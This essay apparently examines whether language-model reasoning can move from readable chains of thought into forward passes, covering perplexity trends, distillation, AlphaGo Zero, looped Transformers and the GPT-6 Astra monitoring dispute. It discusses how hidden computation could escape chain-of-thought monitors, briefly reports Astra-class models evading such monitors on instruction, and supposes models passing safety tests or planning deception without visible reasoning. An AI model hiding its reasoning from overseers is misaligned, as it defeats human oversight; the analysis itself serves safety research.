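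Perplexity is relevant to no-CoT capability because the model can't write its own notes between tokens. If a document contains "17 × 24 = 408" without any working, a model that confidently predicts "408" has either memorised the product or worked it out in a forward pass. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, even though it drastically increases what the model can do. He sees this as a limitation of perplexity as a general measure of AI progress, but it is an advantage for studying what happens inside forward passes.

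Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. The models were tested on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as held out from training. The last column below converts each figure into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

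| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |

These small differences compound over a passage. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes each correct token about 16% more probable, so over 100 tokens the better model gives the actual text about 3 million times the probability.

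Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so the figure has a floor, but nobody knows how low it is. If the floor were 0.6, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed nearly half of the avoidable error, compared with about a quarter if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to correspond to larger gains in intelligence close to the floor.

A model can reach a lower perplexity on code by learning more libraries or how programmers name things, and using that knowledge doesn't take many dependent steps. The perplexity figures alone therefore can't show that OpenAI's models reason better inside a forward pass. The November study supports that claim because it tested no-CoT reasoning separately and found that this reasoning improved as perplexity fell.

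### The pretraining record

The perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the published graph that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. This is the best evidence for the view that the forward pass had stopped improving, at least at OpenAI.

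GPT-4.5 is the main exception. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model so far, without training it to reason at length. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that each 0.5 increase in the GPT version number represented roughly ten times more pretraining compute. According to OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. These scores show that more pretraining brought a large gain, and that reasoning training brought a much larger one at far lower cost. However, all three models could write out their working, so the scores don't measure how well they answer without it.

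GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens on OpenAI's API, 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from there within months. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexities. So in early 2025 OpenAI already had a much better text predictor than the models it sold for the rest of that year. The flat line partly reflects which models were worth selling, as well as what pretraining could achieve.

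Epoch AI reached a similar view in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, published in September 2025. It argued that reasoning training had made extra compute much more valuable after pretraining than during it. OpenAI could have applied that training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more compute and more time for experiments, and competitors were releasing models quickly. Using a smaller base model let OpenAI scale up reasoning training sooner. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because reinforcement learning would eventually become expensive too and OpenAI was adding a lot of computing capacity.

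The perplexity figures for 2026 fit that forecast. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. He reads the graph as showing GPT-6.2 far ahead of GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's next internal model further ahead still. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. OpenAI published perplexities but not the training compute, and there seems to be no compute estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026. Better data or training methods can also lower perplexity without more compute. The evidence therefore suggests that recent base models are better, but not that they are larger.

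Microsoft's result suggests that the improvement extends beyond OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Anthropic and Google had not published equivalent figures when Mowshowitz wrote.

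A change of tokenizer could also distort OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for the switch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 900. At a log-perplexity of 0.91, the older model's total error on the passage is 910. If a newer model cuts the total by 10%, to 819, its log-perplexity is 819 ÷ 900, which is still 0.91. The graph would then show no progress even though the model had improved. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, would avoid the problem.

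Toby Ord has also suggested that the graph's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could explain part of the flat period, but not the fall since GPT-5.3 if OpenAI kept the same tokenizer throughout 2026.

### How better prediction affects long reasoning

In Pachocki's account, pretraining and written reasoning work together. GPT-4, at 0.91, used a chain of thought well enough to make reasoning training worthwhile. OpenAI then spent more than a year giving its models open mathematical problems, and groundbreaking results began when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. If he is right, better forward passes made the written reasoning more productive, which is the joint effect that makes Ord's percentages hard to interpret.

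Mowshowitz accepts the sequence of events but questions the cause. Almost everything about the models was improving at the same time, so we can't determine from a correlation between perplexity and mathematical results how much of the jump came from pretraining. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. He still expects that between about 0.68 and 0.70, more transformative capabilities will appear and the main current methods of checking whether models are aligned will degrade further.

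Developers could slow this trend by using smaller models that reason for longer. In December 2025, OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one that reasoned less, and was easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computation for each request, and Inc. Russia notes that this adds cost and delay for companies that handle millions of them.

### Which kind of shift has happened?

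Forward-pass ability has continued to grow. Greenblatt's tests show clear gains up to late 2025 in doing mathematics and chaining facts without written reasoning, and OpenAI's study finds that reasoning of this kind improves with its base models. OpenAI's mainline base models may have improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but that period ended in 2026.

The gap between performance with and without written reasoning has very probably widened. Without writing out its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could chain three facts a third of the time and failed to chain four, while reasoning models of the same period completed chains of hundreds of steps in text.

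Written reasoning probably supplied a growing share of capability from late 2024 to late 2025, when reasoning training produced large gains on base models that had changed little. Since then, base models have improved quickly and have also made long reasoning more productive, so it is harder to say whether the share is still growing. Measuring it would require testing successive 2026 models on the same new problems, both without written reasoning and with as much as they can use.

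## Can distillation move long reasoning into the forward pass?

Better pretraining improves what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and developers could also train for this directly. They could take answers that a reasoning model reached after ten pages of work and train a model on those answers alone. Enough of this training might teach the model to give such answers immediately, and a monitor would then see none of the reasoning.

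The word "distillation" refers to several procedures that affect the forward pass differently. A developer can train a model on another model's full reasoning, on final answers with the reasoning deleted, or on shortened reasoning. Reasoning models also write some of the text that later base models learn from.

### Copying the full reasoning

The best-known distilled models came out alongside R1. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. About 600,000 of them were reasoning samples, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), and the rest covered writing, role-playing and other general tasks. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

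| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
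| R1 itself | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The 1.5B model solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse at science and programming. It had learned to work through a problem at length, which helps a lot in competition mathematics. Long reasoning presumably couldn't make up for the knowledge that such a small network lacks.

Small models seem to copy long reasoning much more easily than they discover it. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning directly on a 32B Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on the AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Early in the project, DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model. Both models started repeating themselves as their responses got longer, and their AIME scores barely changed.

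All these scores come from models that could reason at length, so they don't measure what a distilled model can do in one forward pass. Nothing in the training pushes the model to go straight from the question to the answer, either. On a set of 366 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. In a sample that long, nearly every training target is the next token of the reasoning, and by the time the answer comes, the model can usually copy it from a line or two above. The distilled model therefore learns to take the next small step with all the earlier steps in its context. Some of those steps may strengthen its forward passes, for instance when the text states a product without showing the working.

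### Training on answers alone

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Meta had Llama-2-70B-chat solve problems with extra written steps, then discarded the steps and trained the same model to produce the final answers directly. (System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' names for quick, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.) The team had no answer key, so they kept only answers that the model reached consistently, as judged, for example, by a majority vote over several attempts.

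The extra steps varied by task. For two simple puzzles, the model first rephrased the question. For trivia questions that came with a misleading opinion, it rewrote the question without the opinion. To judge which of two chatbot responses was better, it listed criteria, scored the responses on each one separately and averaged the scores. For the math word problems in GSM8K, it used an ordinary chain of thought.

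| Task | Direct answer | With extra steps | After training on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Agreeing with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On three of the five tasks, the trained model did better than the method that produced its training data, which is possible because the consistency filter removes many wrong answers. But the 98% for joining letters probably came in large part from the model learning what the task required. When Yu and colleagues trained it on its own direct answers, filtered the same way, it still reached 69.5%.

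The trained models also didn't always answer in one pass. They wrote about 25 tokens on the letter puzzle and 50 on the coin puzzle, enough to do some of the reasoning in the visible answer.

Judging is a clearer example. The trained judge wrote 4 tokens where the original method used about 2,100, and its verdicts matched human judgments more often. Swapping the order of the two responses changed its verdict 12% of the time, compared with 57% for the untrained model. The task suits a forward pass well because a network can assess the independent criteria in parallel, and averaging the results adds few sequential steps.

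The method failed completely on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues suggest that mathematics needs a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. However, the training set was small and noisy, with 7,461 questions and wrong answers to about 43% of them. GSM8K's school word problems usually take only a few steps, so a lack of layers is unlikely to explain the failure.

### Removing the steps gradually

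Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got much further by removing the reasoning steps gradually. They first trained a model to write out its reasoning in full, then deleted tokens from the start of that reasoning on a fixed schedule, usually eight more with each pass through the training data, until only the question and answer were left.

If $x$ is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the tokens of the working and $y$ is the answer, the model at each stage learns to minimise

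$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x)$$

where $s$ is the number of tokens removed so far. At $s = 0$ this is ordinary chain-of-thought training. At $s = m$ the model has to produce the answer from the question alone.

For 12 × 34, the full working is 48 + 360. Deng and colleagues wrote every number with the ones digit first, so the model initially wrote 84 + 063 and then the answer, 804. After the first removal it wrote 4 + 063 before the answer, and after the sixth it wrote only 804.

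The experiments used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers. When it wrote out its full working, it got every multiplication problem in the table right.

| Digits in each number | Tokens of working | Accuracy when trained without working | Accuracy after gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 0% | 99% |

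In both columns, the same network answers without writing out any steps. So GPT-2 Small always had enough layers for nine-digit multiplication, but ordinary training didn't produce the right weights. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) partly explains why by reverse-engineering a model trained to multiply without its written steps. To get each digit of the answer right, a network has to combine digits that are far apart in the question. The model had learned those connections, but standard training doesn't steer a Transformer toward them.

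Success depended heavily on the details of the procedure. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, trained a network to imitate the internal states of a second network that wrote out its working. That reached 97% on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit. Even with gradual removal, training failed when Deng and colleagues deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8, or deleted from the end of the working instead of the beginning. The result could also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Of two otherwise identical runs on nine-digit multiplication, both at the normal pace, one learned the task and the other failed.

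It also takes a lot of compute. At 8 tokens per pass, removing 246 tokens takes about 31 passes through 808,000 training problems. At the same pace, removing 8,793 tokens, the average length of R1's reasoning, would take about 1,100 passes. A larger model might tolerate faster removal, but nobody has shown this for chains of that length.

Results on GSM8K were more mixed. Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 38% when trained on answers alone and 51% after gradual removal of the steps, so gradual removal recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. It recovered almost nothing for Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, which scored 74% with written steps, 28% when trained on answers alone and 31% after gradual removal.

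Mistral reached 38% when trained on answers alone, compared with 7% for Yu and colleagues' model. Mistral was a tenth of the size but had about fifty times as many training examples, so Yu and colleagues' failure was probably due in part to too little data.

The models lost accuracy on the word problems but almost none on nine-digit multiplication, even though the word problems in this dataset needed only about 24 tokens of working, a tenth of what the multiplication needed. So we can't predict how easily a network can absorb reasoning from its length. Multiplication follows the same procedure every time, and the network learned it from hundreds of thousands of examples. For a word problem, the model first has to work out which steps to take.

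### Shortening the chain

A developer can also train the model to write a shorter chain of thought. The Chinese company Moonshot AI penalised length so heavily in training Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning is a paragraph at most. Another method is to train a model on the shortest of its own successful attempts. Deng and colleagues cite Searchformer, a network that learned to imitate a standard search algorithm. After training on shorter searches, it needed fewer steps than its original examples had used.

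A shorter chain may mean that the model has dropped unnecessary text, such as a third check of the same sum, or that it now does some steps internally. Deng and colleagues' results for eleven-digit multiplication are a clear case of internal work, because their examples contained no unnecessary text. GPT-2 Small still needed to write some steps, since it couldn't do these problems with all the working removed. With only some of it removed, the model got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as with the full working.

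(Eleven digits is not a hard limit for 12 layers. Deng and colleagues note that another group taught a network of the same size to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps, by mixing easier problems into the training data.)

Ordinary reasoning models write so much that training could remove most of their text without making their chains short. If training cut R1's reasoning on competition problems by 90%, the model would still write about 880 tokens per problem, more than the 711 that GPT-4o wrote on the same set. The text would probably not shrink evenly. R1 already uses fewer than 100 tokens on a question like 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 on the hardest competition problems, and DeepSeek expects training a model to manage a token budget to widen this difference. Easy steps would then disappear from the text first, and hard problems would still require pages of reasoning.

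### Reasoning models as authors of training data

Base models train on a growing amount of text written by reasoning models. The effect depends on whether that text includes the reasoning behind it. Pretraining on a full chain of thought is much like training on R1's samples, and mostly teaches the model to reason in writing. But a reasoning model's code and articles often circulate without the reasoning that produced them. A base model that learns to predict this text is training on answers alone, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but without the filter and on a much wider range of problems.

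Suppose a reasoning model uses 20,000 tokens to find an error in a widely used program, and the corrected program then appears on hundreds of websites. The next base model can learn to write the correct version without reasoning first. It does so by recall, which needs little depth, and it may be no better at finding a different error.

There is little public evidence about the size of this effect. To check that its results didn't depend on reasoning text in the pretraining data, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce long reasoning in a model that has never seen any from a reasoning model. The experiment didn't measure how much later base models gained from such text.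 OpenAI's November study examined model-generated training data, but its main findings link that data to control over the chain of thought, not to better no-CoT reasoning.

### What AlphaGo Zero's network learned from search

The argument that distillation could do much more depends on repeating the process. A model reasons at length to reach better answers than it could give immediately, and training on those answers improves its immediate responses. Each step of its later reasoning then comes from a stronger network, so it reaches even better answers, which become the next round of training data.

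A Go program did exactly this. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher, and Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how the loop worked. A neural network looked at the board and produced two things in one forward pass: a probability $\mathbf{p}$ for each possible move and an estimate $v$ of who would win. Before each move in its practice games, the program also ran a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, using the network to choose which ones to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. The search produced its own move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, usually much better than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce

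$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the actual winner of the game (+1 or −1). The first term makes the network better at predicting who wins. The second pulls its immediate choice of move towards the choice it reached after searching. The third keeps the weights small.

The larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. DeepMind then compared its Elo rating with those of earlier programs and of the program's network alone, which played the move it scored highest, without search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

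| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero's network learned to play almost as well in a single forward pass as AlphaGo Fan did with five seconds of search per move on 176 GPUs. This is the strongest evidence that distillation can move a large amount of slow computation into a fast network.

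Search still added 2,130 points at the end of training. If the scale holds over such a large gap, the odds would favour the version with search by more than 100,000 to 1. The loop made the network much stronger, but search remained useful, partly because a stronger network made the search more effective.

Human beginners at Go learn early about "ladders", in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board in a long series of forced moves. The outcome can depend on a stone at the far side. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in training. They don't test why, but we would expect this if long dependent sequences are the hardest thing to absorb into a forward pass.

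This loop is also unusually easy to run in Go. The rules determine who won, and the search gives a target probability for every legal move, which is much more informative than a single verdict of right or wrong. DeepSeek tried a similar tree search while developing R1 and gave up on it. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek had to limit the search's branching, and the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also couldn't train a network to evaluate half-finished reasoning reliably enough. It warns that its failure doesn't show the approach can't work.

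A long chain of thought can play the same role as a tree search, so language models don't necessarily need one. Yu and colleagues propose repeating their method continuously, so that a model can write out its reasoning only for tasks it can't yet do well, but their experiments cover one round.

### Which problems can fit into one pass

A fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps any training method can put into a forward pass. This limit matters only for problems that need those steps in sequence, and written reasoning often has more sequential steps than the problem requires.

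Multiplication is a good example. On paper, 47 × 36 takes a series of steps, but its four digit products, 7 × 6 = 42, 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 3 = 21 and 4 × 3 = 12, don't depend on one another. A network can compute them all in the same layer. Adding the two that belong in the tens column gives 45, and the answer is 42 + 450 + 1,200 = 1,692. Two nine-digit numbers have 81 digit products, which need a wider network but hardly a deeper one. Multiplication is in TC⁰, the constant-depth class, so it is no contradiction that GPT-2 Small could replace 246 tokens of working with 12 layers. (It also had some help from the answer itself. It wrote up to 18 digits, starting with the ones, and each new forward pass could read the digits already written and carry from them.)

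Repeated squaring behaves differently. If we start with 3 and repeatedly square, keeping only the last two digits each time, we get 9, then 81, 61, 21 and 41 repeating forever. A network trained only on answers could learn this cycle and immediately report that the 1,000th squaring gives 21, although a person following the instructions would need 1,000 steps.

Now make one change. Instead of keeping the last two digits, keep the remainder after dividing by a particular 600-digit number, the product of two large secret primes. The cycle becomes far too long to learn. Without the primes, nobody knows a way to get the 1,000th result except to do the squarings one after another. Cryptographers rely on this to make puzzles that take a long time to solve however many computers work on them at once. A model with a chain of thought could write down each result and continue from it. A 100-layer network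 would probably need several layers for each squaring, so it would run out after a few dozen at most. A million solved examples would not help it with a new starting number. (As with the cups in the theory of circuits, this rests on a widely held conjecture and not on a proof.)

Most practical problems fall between these examples. Diagnosing a common software fault or choosing a move in a familiar type of position may take an expert a long time at first, but the same patterns recur, and training can make them quick to recognize. The difficulty returns when a problem combines familiar patterns in a new order and each result determines what to do next.

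The same is true of deception. A model could learn to pass a familiar kind of safety test without long reasoning, but a plan that has to adapt to a company's security measures would be much harder to distill.

### Models with two modes

Several developers of open-weight models now build single networks that can either reason at length or answer immediately. Both modes use the same weights, so if reasoning training strengthens forward passes, immediate answers should improve too.

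Alibaba trained its larger Qwen3 models, released in 2025, in four stages. It first trained them on examples of long reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the third stage, which it calls "thinking mode fusion", it trained them to answer without a chain of thought when the prompt contains a certain tag. In the last stage, it used reinforcement learning on about 20 kinds of task.

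For GLM-4.5, Zhipu AI instead trained three specialist models from the same base model, one for reasoning, one for general chat and one for agents (models that act through software tools), and then distilled all three into a single model. R1 has no separate mode for immediate answers, but the 200,000 general samples in its training data served a related purpose, because reasoning training alone had left R1-Zero poor at writing and open-ended questions.

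It is hard to tell whether any of this improved the forward pass, because Qwen3 still reasons in its visible answers when its thinking mode is off. If it scores higher than an older chat model with thinking off, some of the improvement may come from reasoning that has moved from the thinking section into the answer.

The form of the training data makes such leakage likely. A reasoning model's response usually consists of a long private section followed by an answer for the user, and on a mathematics problem that answer is often a worked solution of several hundred tokens. If a developer deletes the private section and trains on the rest, the model learns to write a concise solution. Training would do much to push the model to reason within a forward pass only if the answers were a bare number or a single choice, and few users want answers like that.

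With open weights, researchers could run a cleaner test by comparing a model's no-CoT capability on new problems before and after its developer merged the modes.

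## What changes when a model repeats its layers before each token?

Distillation can make better use of a network's layers, but it doesn't add any. A developer can lengthen the sequence of steps a network performs before it picks a token by running some of its layers several times. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and they call such a network a looped Transformer. The extra computation is test-time compute because it happens while the model is in use. A model can therefore use much more test-time compute without adding any text to the chain of thought for a monitor to read.

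### How the loop works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. It produces each token in four stages:

1. Two opening layers turn the input into lists of numbers, $e$.
2. The software fills a second set of lists, the state $s_0$, with random numbers.
3. Four middle layers combine $e$ with the current state to produce a new state. They do this $r$ times, with the same weights each time.
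4. Two closing layers turn the final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The third stage is

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \quad i = 1, \dots, r$$

where $R$ stands for the four middle layers. Supplying $e$ on every loop keeps the computation tied to the question. With 32 loops, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence.

Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, averaging 32. Most draws were somewhat lower and a few were much higher. After training, whoever runs the model can fix the number of loops or have the software stop once another loop barely changes the predicted probabilities. With the stopping rule, Huginn used about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, so the number of loops is a poor guide to how many logical steps a problem takes.

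A network doesn't automatically learn to use its loops. In one failed training run, the model learned early to ignore the incoming state and predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32.

### What the loops bought

Geiping and colleagues also trained a model with the same layers as Huginn but no repetition, on less text than the final Huginn. The second row below shows Huginn at the same point in training.

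| Model | Training tokens | Loops | GSM8K (math word problems) | ARC Challenge (hard science questions) | SciQ (science facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without repetition | 180 billion | 1 | 2.2% | 27.0% | 73.2% |
| Huginn, early | 180 billion | 32 | 10.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |
| Huginn, final | 800 billion | 1 | 0.0% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| Huginn, final | 800 billion | 32 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 93.5% |

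Huginn's jump from 0% to 42% on GSM8K doesn't measure how much the model can work out before its first token. The 0% came from a single loop, which training almost never used, so the model was bound to do badly. The 42% reflects both looping and writing, because the prompt's eight worked examples led the model to write out its steps.

The comparison with the twin is fairer. In that comparison, the loops multiplied the GSM8K score by almost five, but 32 loops also took about 16 times as many layer-steps. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Huginn performed about as well as the first OLMo 7B, an open model from an earlier generation. OLMo 2 7B, trained on five times as much text as Huginn, scored 67% on GSM8K.

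Recall benefits less from extra loops. Huginn's SciQ score was 93.6% with 16 loops and 93.5% with 32. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, that measured memory and reasoning separately. It found that looping barely changed how much information the model stored but improved performance on multi-step mathematics.

### Carrying hidden states between tokens

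Looping leaves the written tokens in place, but Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) replaced some of them in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, feeds the state from the top of the network back in at the bottom as the next input, where a word would normally go. After several such steps, the model returns to ordinary text and answers.

In Huginn's standard setup, each run of hidden computation ends when the model picks a token, and the next run starts from a new random state. In Coconut, the hidden computation continues from one position to the next. A hundred such steps in a 100-layer network would apply 10,000 layers in sequence without producing any readable text.

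An internal state can also hold much more information than a token. Huginn's state at each position is a list of 5,280 numbers, which take up 84,480 bits at 16 bits per number. One token from its vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits. The network probably uses only a small part of that capacity, but Hao and colleagues found that a single state could represent several possible next steps at once. Their method, Coconut, did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require searching through alternatives.

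*Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) reports that latent reasoning did worse than written reasoning in mathematics. It also notes that there are no examples of correct latent reasoning to train on. Human writing contains plenty of examples of reasoning in words.

The two designs are easy to combine. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could start each token's loops from the previous token's final state without retraining, which saved one or two loops per token. The "full-bandwidth transformer", an August 2026 design that Raschka describes, feeds the last hidden state into the next pass together with the chosen word. These models still write readable text, but they also pass a hidden state from one token to the next. Their opaque serial depth, the longest computation that doesn't pass through readable text, therefore grows with every token. A 100-layer network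 that writes 10,000 tokens could perform a hidden computation of up to a million layer-steps.

### How many loops would replace a written chain?

Looping alone adds far fewer layer-steps than writing many tokens does. If a 100-layer network runs its middle 50 layers four times, each token gets 50 + 50 × 4 = 250 layer-steps instead of 100. An ordinary 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can take up to 1,000,000 layer-steps.

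| Runs of the middle 50 layers | Layer-steps before one token | Tokens an ordinary 100-layer model would write for the same number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 1,650 | 16.5 |
| 64 | 3,250 | 32.5 |
| 199 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 19,999 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

So the network would have to run its middle layers about 20,000 times to match the long chain, but only about 200 times to match a paragraph. The figures could be lower, because many written tokens carry no intermediate result, while every loop passes on the full state. They could be higher, because each loop reuses the same weights and may stop adding anything useful long before the network reaches those counts.

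Delay and memory use also limit the number of loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop adds to the delay before every token and normally increases memory use, because the software stores separate intermediate results for each layer on each loop. Recent open models use few loops. Raschka reports that Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, and that its developers found a third run gave too little improvement to be worthwhile. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times.

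### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported at the start of September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it show less of its thinking. According to the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article described a method similar to Geiping and colleagues' and said that OpenAI was limiting use of the method to keep the chain of thought readable.

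Jakub Pachocki replied a few hours later that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and he blamed "confused reporting". He said OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and that strengthening that monitoring is a core goal of its research. He also called the technique fragile and said the trend was negative, for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

Pachocki's statement doesn't mention loops. Axios reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that OpenAI disputes The Information's report. But according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which implies that Astra loops. About a week later, Raschka still knew of no official confirmation. He thought looping highly likely, but noted that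 a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

Astra therefore probably uses some looping, but the number of loops isn't public. The LessWrong post's figure of three or four is a guess. The limit on depth is OpenAI's claim, which outsiders can't check without access to the model. GPT-4's depth isn't public either. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, the limit would be 200, and the network in the example above could run its middle layers three times but not four.

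Some coverage overstated the change. Huginn and Astra can both write a chain of thought, but Kahn writes that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka describes, compared looped and ordinary models matched for computation per token, parameters and memory. It estimated that the looped models needed about 7% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well, while Kahn cites savings of 50% to 90% in computing power.

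It is also unclear whether looping made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when instructed to, but this doesn't show that looping was the cause. Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for the same accuracy, which could mean that reasoning is moving out of the text. But Raschka points out that Sol also needs far fewer tokens than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, and that more capable models may simply make fewer mistakes.

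### Could OpenAI turn up the depth?

The main worry was about later models. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra itself would be much harder to monitor, but *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts* reports his fear that OpenAI could greatly increase the recurrence and destroy this form of monitoring. Tech Brew's *Astra’s black box problem* quotes a stronger warning from Ryan Greenblatt that the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

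After Pachocki's reply, Greenblatt welcomed the information about depth but said it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could already run Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the model's hidden reasoning was a large jump above the trend. He also asked whether the design would make it natural to add much more depth in a future training run. Knowing Astra's current depth isn't enough to answer any of these questions.

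*The Specter Of Neuralese*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, defends Pachocki's comparison. It argues that if a plot takes 1,000 layers of processing, a network that reaches 1,000 by looping is no more dangerous than one with 1,000 separate layers. That seems right for two models of equal depth, but an ordinary network's depth is fixed before training. A developer can train a looped model with few loops, which uses less compute, and try more loops later.

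Whether the higher setting would help depends on how the model was trained. Huginn, which was trained with widely varying numbers of loops, kept improving up to 64 loops, twice its training average, and reached 47% on GSM8K. That version also averaged the weights from several points in training, so the extra loops don't account for the whole gain. A model trained with only two or three loops might gain little from ten, and OpenAI hasn't said how it trained Astra.

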